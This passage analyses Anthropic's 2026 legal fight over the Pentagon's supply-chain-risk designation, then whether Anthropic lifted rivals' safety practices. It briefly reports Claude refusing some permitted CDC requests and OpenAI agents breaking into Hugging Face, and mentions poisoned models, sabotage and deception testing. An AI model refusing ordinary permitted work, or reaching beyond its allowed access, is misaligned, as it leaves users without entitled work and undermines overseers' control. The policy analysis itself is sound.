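Her decision rested partly on how little evidence the government had. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one himself while he was still negotiating with the company. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic had no access to the installed models, and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other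 AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version before they use it.

The remaining question was trust. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

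The government argued that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused silently, since the risk would have been the same. Lin disagreed, noting that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and no one at the Pentagon had called them a danger. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public. She also thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic.

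Her reasoning is strongest against the order to contractors, which the government conceded had no legal basis. A customer that only wanted different terms did not need to forbid contractors such as boot makers to use Claude. Her reasoning is less conclusive about the designation. The restrictions were indeed old, but "any lawful use" became a condition of every AI contract only in January, so a clash was likely that winter even if Amodei had never given an interview.

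Lin left the Pentagon free to decline Claude and choose another supplier by ordinary means, which seems to be all that civilian control of the military requires.

### The appeal in Washington

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

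Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function to the government. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal denies the user a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the law requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

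Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but this did not persuade the appeals court majority. The judges reasoned that AI models go out of date quickly and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would have to keep accepting new versions that Anthropic had trained. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

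There was some evidence for this worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's finding that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, found that Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix, but an army in combat might not have time to wait for one.

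On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Lin had focused on different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute, which Michael's memo gave as a reason for distrust. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower 2010 law, but its account of why Hegseth acted is hard to reconcile with hers.

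Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions from the start. She also thought that, under the ruling, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

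OpenAI's agreement lends some support to her warning. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it while the Pentagon is using the system, which gives it more power to interfere than Anthropic had. On the majority's reading, that power could also count as a risk that someone will manipulate the product. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI has accepted all lawful uses and so has less reason to interfere. That may be a sensible judgment about a supplier, but it makes the designation depend on whether the defence secretary trusts the company, much as Lin had said.

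*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the military's systems, but other agencies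 may use it, as may contractors in their unrelated business.

### Who should decide?

The government's best argument, also made by Palantir and Luckey, is that elected officials, not suppliers, should set the limits. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and a general who breaks them can go to prison. The majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks of a new technology.

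Anthropic's exclusions are also less clear than they sound. It is hard to say how many Americans an agency can watch before surveillance becomes "mass", or whether a weapon is fully autonomous if an operator could have stopped it but wasn't watching. Someone has to settle such questions, perhaps in the middle of an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin saw this as an offer of flexibility, and it may have been, but a commander facing an incoming missile would see the call as a delay.

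Anthropic can reply that it never claimed a say over particular operations. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy another. This is a good answer to the charge that it wanted a veto, but a weaker one if Claude was much better than the alternatives. Anthropic would then have been as hard to replace as Palantir was at ICE, and its refusal would have been close to a veto.

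The company's argument about weapons is mainly technical. It knows how its models fail, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for a purpose should say so, as an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum speed. A supplier does not have to risk its reputation on a customer's tests, though the Pentagon also tests weapons and might reasonably want to reach its own conclusion.

The argument about surveillance is more political. Amodei is right that the law on purchased data did not anticipate AI, and intelligence officials have acknowledged that government purchases of such data raise privacy concerns. Members of both parties in Congress object to the practice, but Congress has not banned it. A government might say that a company should not enforce a law that legislators have failed to pass. But agreeing to "any lawful use" commits the supplier in advance to whatever the law allows,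 including things that nobody in Congress has ever considered, and a company can decline that commitment without changing the law.

Both sides agreed on the simplest solution, which was for the Pentagon to use another contractor. Amodei said that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and offered to help it switch, and Hegseth said that he had other vendors. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of subcontractors' work on military systems, but it does not justify trying to cut a company off from every business that deals with the armed forces.

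### What happened to other suppliers' terms

The strongest evidence that Anthropic led its rivals to adopt stricter terms is that OpenAI amended its contract to mention purchased data. Amodei had raised that specific concern on 26 February, and OpenAI's first contract did not mention it. The two red lines are weaker evidence, because OpenAI already claimed to share them and could have written them into its contract for its own reasons. OpenAI was facing public criticism when it amended the contract, so Anthropic may have had its effect mainly by telling the public what to look for. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

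The improvement did not become an industry norm. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to use AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them. Hegseth's January order requires such contracts to allow any lawful use, and the legal experts Nolan consulted thought the limits in Google's agreement did not bind the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for its terms to be open to everyone, but few other companies' agreements seem to include its stricter wording on surveillance.

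The January order lowered the standard before Anthropic refused, so blaming the company for it would be unfair. But the punishment may have helped keep the standard low. A supplier that wanted restrictions already risked losing a contract, and after February it also risked a designation that could frighten off its other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about doing business with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

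Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. It had reason to estimate high because it was suing over the losses, and Lin's injunction prevented some of them. The refusal also brought in some business, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. Even so, Anthropic kept limits that a large customer had demanded it drop, knowing that the customer meant to retaliate. That is good evidence that the Pentagon had not captured Anthropic on these two points, and neither Paragon nor Palantir has shown anything comparable.

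The episode is weaker evidence that Anthropic was right to enter the market. For about two years the Pentagon had a supplier with two written limits on military use, which would be a benefit if the limits prevented anything. But Anthropic also showed the military how useful such models could be on classified networks, and its competitors then took over the work on looser terms. OpenAI says it had held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready. If that is true, the company best known for caution took on this work before a less cautious rival did. By 2025 the Pentagon was spending heavily on several AI companies and would surely have brought these models onto its classified networks before long, but Anthropic may have made that happen sooner.

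The Pentagon found a supplier to replace Anthropic, which had set limits on the use of Claude, in a day, but gave itself six months to switch. Anthropic continued to supply Claude in the meantime, at nominal cost, because American forces were by then at war with Iran and depended on it. Its refusal therefore did not interrupt any military operation, and Anthropic had never intended it to.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. In early September Michael insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic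 a supply chain risk, official says*. The Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes because several companies made models nearly as good. Officials came back to talk when Anthropic had a capability that the others lacked, though nothing public shows that they accepted its two exclusions in return.

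## Has a safety-focused AI developer pulled its rivals upward?

Anthropic's rivals took over its military work on looser terms, but the company also hopes to influence them through what it calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic set out "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". If that works, a developer with weak safeguards should lose customers, staff or public trust until it improves. Two of Anthropic's practices have clear enough dates to test this: its published safety framework and its decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

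### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards its developer must have ready. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If tests showed that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic needed certain protections against misuse and theft. If it could not provide them in time, it would pause.

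OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The companies name their danger levels differently, but the frameworks share a basic design distinctive enough to suggest copying.

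It is less clear that rivals copied the idea from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed it in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, and together they pitched it to AI developers. Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Before the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the third, in Paris in February 2025.

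Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, when it presumably knew what it was about to sign. Meta signed in Seoul and published its framework a week before the Paris summit. That deadline explains Meta's timing much better than competition with Anthropic. Only OpenAI moved early enough for direct imitation to be a good explanation, and it also had the British request and METR's pitch to respond to. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's finances and founding thesis, similarly warns that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks resemble each other.

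Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the two state laws. The laws now hold competitors to a practice that began as one company's policy and that they might never have copied. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, although legislators did more than competition to spread the practice. But the laws are weaker than Anthropic's original policy. They largely leave each developer to decide which safeguards are enough, and none requires a pause.

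Several developers came to include an exception for competition in their safety policies. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. METR had recommended this kind of flexibility to all developers in 2023, reasoning that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind and leave the most advanced AI to careless ones.

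### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline in the Pentagon dispute. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The commitments Anthropic makes alone are fairly modest. It will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters, access controls and security measures. If a model could seriously sabotage the company's own work, Anthropic will publish details of the model's abilities and how it monitors them. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

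The more demanding safeguards now depend on other companies. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model and, at certain thresholds, make a "strong argument" that the model does not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It says it will work towards both, but no longer promises to do either alone. It also removed the language that implied it would pause.

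Anthropic's old policy started from strict future safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The leader in a race to the top is supposed to go first, but if every developer adopted this rule, each could wait for the others. Another new pledge partly makes up for this. If a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable. A rival considering an expensive safeguard then has less reason to fear that Anthropic will gain an advantage by not adopting it.

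The Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine than they had before. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on AI that automates research, then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. But the policy requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Otherwise Anthropic decides whether anyone else checks its work, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

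### Honesty or capture?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. He argues that the old version worked when it set a target the company could reach. Many teams had to cooperate to protect against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy.

The next set of targets applied above higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, so staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He does not think staff made unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure.

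Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the evidence on other dangers to be similarly inconclusive for a long time. A company that paused in those conditions might seem to be raising a false alarm, and he thinks some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

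Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept much of it. They think Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have caused a scandal and a frank Risk Report may not cause one. Other companies could also cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. They point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

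The charge of capture has some support. Anthropic gave up the limit as it was becoming likely to matter, and before the company had lost anything by keeping it. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, according to *Two Anthropics*, and investors who pay that much would be unlikely to welcome a promise to stop. But nobody has shown that an investor or customer asked for the change, and Karnofsky had been pressing for it for about a year. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, and it refused the Pentagon that week at considerable cost.

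Competition explains the decision better than pressure from any particular customer or investor does. Anthropic said that if it fell behind, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Here the company used this safer-participant argument to justify dropping a safeguard. The same reasoning could justify dropping any limit that threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier, so a promise that depends on this reasoning is weakest when keeping the promise would most harm the company's competitive position.

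The reasoning also assumes that rivals will keep going whatever Anthropic does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that the fact that other companies are racing does not show that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities that each hurry to drag in a wooden horse before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. If the companies are mistaken about what they would gain, they may be open to persuasion to slow down, and giving up on coordination would be premature.

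### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than such tests could catch. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

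Anthropic had no clear lead in the earlier stages of this practice. METR had tested versions of both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 by early 2023. METR's list of its work dates its review of an Anthropic risk report to 28 October 2025, five days after its summary of a review of methods OpenAI had used. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

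The sequence that autumn is much better evidence for a race to the top. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on the day of the essay. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. Altman repeated the unusual and demanding detail of employee-level access, though no law or summit had set a deadline. The pressure on both companies after the Hugging Face break-in does not explain why their promises matched so closely.

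Outsiders then tried to make both companies keep their promises. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement. A few days later OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026).

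Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff members would have employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing narrower terms for four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand the inner workings of their models, which Mowshowitz says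 looks more like contract work.

The terms do protect the evaluators' independence in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

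NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not amount to employee-level access but welcomes it as a start. Altman matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but OpenAI took two months to deliver something narrower. The programme is still a real change at a major competitor, and it probably would not have happened in this form without Anthropic.

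OpenAI, however, presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, date the accord to 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, and says the United States will continue to rely on self-regulation.

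*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. The accord extended outside checking to companies that had made no promise like Altman's, but in a weaker form. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat normally did.

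### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Even if Anthropic improved its rivals' safety policies, it may have done more to speed up the technology that makes those policies necessary. It attracts money and engineers, forces competitors to keep up, and shows them what is possible.

Anthropic has grown fast. *Two Anthropics* traces its funding from $124 million in 2021 to the $30 billion round in February 2026, and puts its spending commitments on computing power at about $78 billion through 2028. Revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $10 billion by late 2025. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic is now winning the race it warns about. The company is preparing to go public and telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue.

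These figures don't show how much of the activity is new. Some investors would otherwise have put their money into OpenAI or another AI company, and some staff would have worked for one, but nobody has measured either share. An engineer who left OpenAI for Anthropic added nothing to the total, but one who would have refused to build frontier models anywhere less concerned with safety did add to it. A reputation for being careful is likely to attract such engineers, much as it won Paragon customers who could not have bought from NSO.

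Critics often start with work done before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and several other future founders of Anthropic worked on those models. In 2020 some of them published the "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Amodei had also helped develop a method of training models on human feedback, as safety research. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a mass product. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, concluded that no other company put comparable money into scaling until ChatGPT appeared.

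If Hao is right, powerful AI was less inevitable in 2019 than its builders said. But this evidence covers the founders' work at OpenAI, not what Anthropic added after 2021. Anthropic's first important decision, to hold Claude back in 2022, arguably slowed the field. Google also had a capable chatbot it had not opened to the public. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November led both companies to drop their restraint within months.

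Anthropic later became less cautious about leading the field. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood Amodei to have a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees have since said this was a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than any competing model. The company had published no clear rule against this, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke a promise or some of its supporters had misunderstood its position.

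Anthropic's products have also given rivals something to copy. The company launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. *Two Anthropics* suggests judging the race to the top by whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities, and finds that capabilities have been spreading faster. Claude Code fits that finding, since rivals took two and four months to match it and three and eight months to match the safety framework. But this compares only one product with one policy, and both rivals may already have been building their tools.

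A developer can also learn from a stronger model without its maker's consent, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic favours restricting China's access to advanced chips, so the accusation suits its policy goals. If it is true, a careful company's work directly improved its competitors' models, and those models may not have inherited its safeguards.

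Estimates of how much all this has sped up AI development range from a few months to several years, and they are guesses. The direct effect can be roughly estimated from the gap between leading models. If a rival would have released an equally capable model four months after Anthropic did, Anthropic brought that capability forward by about four months. But the rival might have moved more slowly without Anthropic to chase, and nobody can observe how much more slowly. The gap therefore gives some idea of the minimum acceleration but little idea of the total.

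Anthropic's main reply, which it gave in 2023, is that some safety research needs frontier models. Apollo's case for employee-level access supports this, since a researcher who sees only the finished model can miss problems that arose in training. But it also weakens the argument for founding another developer, because METR and Apollo are studying frontier models at companies they do not own, without adding a competitor to the market. They lack control, however. OpenAI's evaluators have weeks or months, within limits that OpenAI agreed to, while Anthropic's researchers can study Claude at every stage and change how the company trains it.

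Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models. That is a good reason to want careful people in charge of any model that someone is going to build, but it does not show that the benefits of one more careful developer outweigh the risks of faster development.

### The last developer

Competition improves some kinds of safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, observes that when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, customers complain and its developer hurries to fix it. Once one company has a solution, its rivals need one too. But most customers will never notice whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they put much less pressure on developers to prevent that.

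Adler's larger objection is that pressure on most companies does not guarantee that the last one will improve. He cites Meta's 17-month delay as evidence of how slow a race to the top can be. A private security company that improves makes its own guards less dangerous, whatever the worst company does, but one careless AI developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the chances are independent. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

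1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If four of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the fifth changes nothing, it becomes

1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.99) ≈ 1.4%

The race to the top has removed more than two-thirds of the danger. Most of what remains comes from the fifth developer, and the total risk could not fall below 1% even if the other four became perfectly safe. A sixth developer, however careful, adds its own risk and helps only if it makes the others safer.

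Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs a legal minimum, and Amodei has moved towards the same view. Until 2025 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws. When California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, the company asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Amodei explains that the risks were still too unclear for legislators to target well. A critic could answer that waiting for clear risks also spared Anthropic some binding rules while it was growing.

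In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground, and cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as proof that the danger had arrived. His proposal partly answered Williams and Freund, who had written that a company that blames its weaker promises on a collective problem should campaign harder for a collective solution. Amodei also said that Anthropic's peers had "come around" to its positions. They may have been following Anthropic or reacting to the same models and incidents.

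In his September essay, he went further and asked the whole industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, saying that rivals would not do the same. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, both responded favourably to the essay. Their agreement doesn't commit their companies to anything, but it is some reason to doubt that coordination was hopeless.

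In November Amodei set out principles for a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The evaluator principle would make the promise that Altman matched in September a legal duty for every developer covered, including any that had never wanted to compete on safety.

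Karpf accepts the case for regulation but does not want Amodei to design it, because the leading company has the most to gain from deciding how fast everyone else may go. Legislators could address that objection by setting the limits themselves and treating the proposal as evidence of what a leading developer says it would accept.
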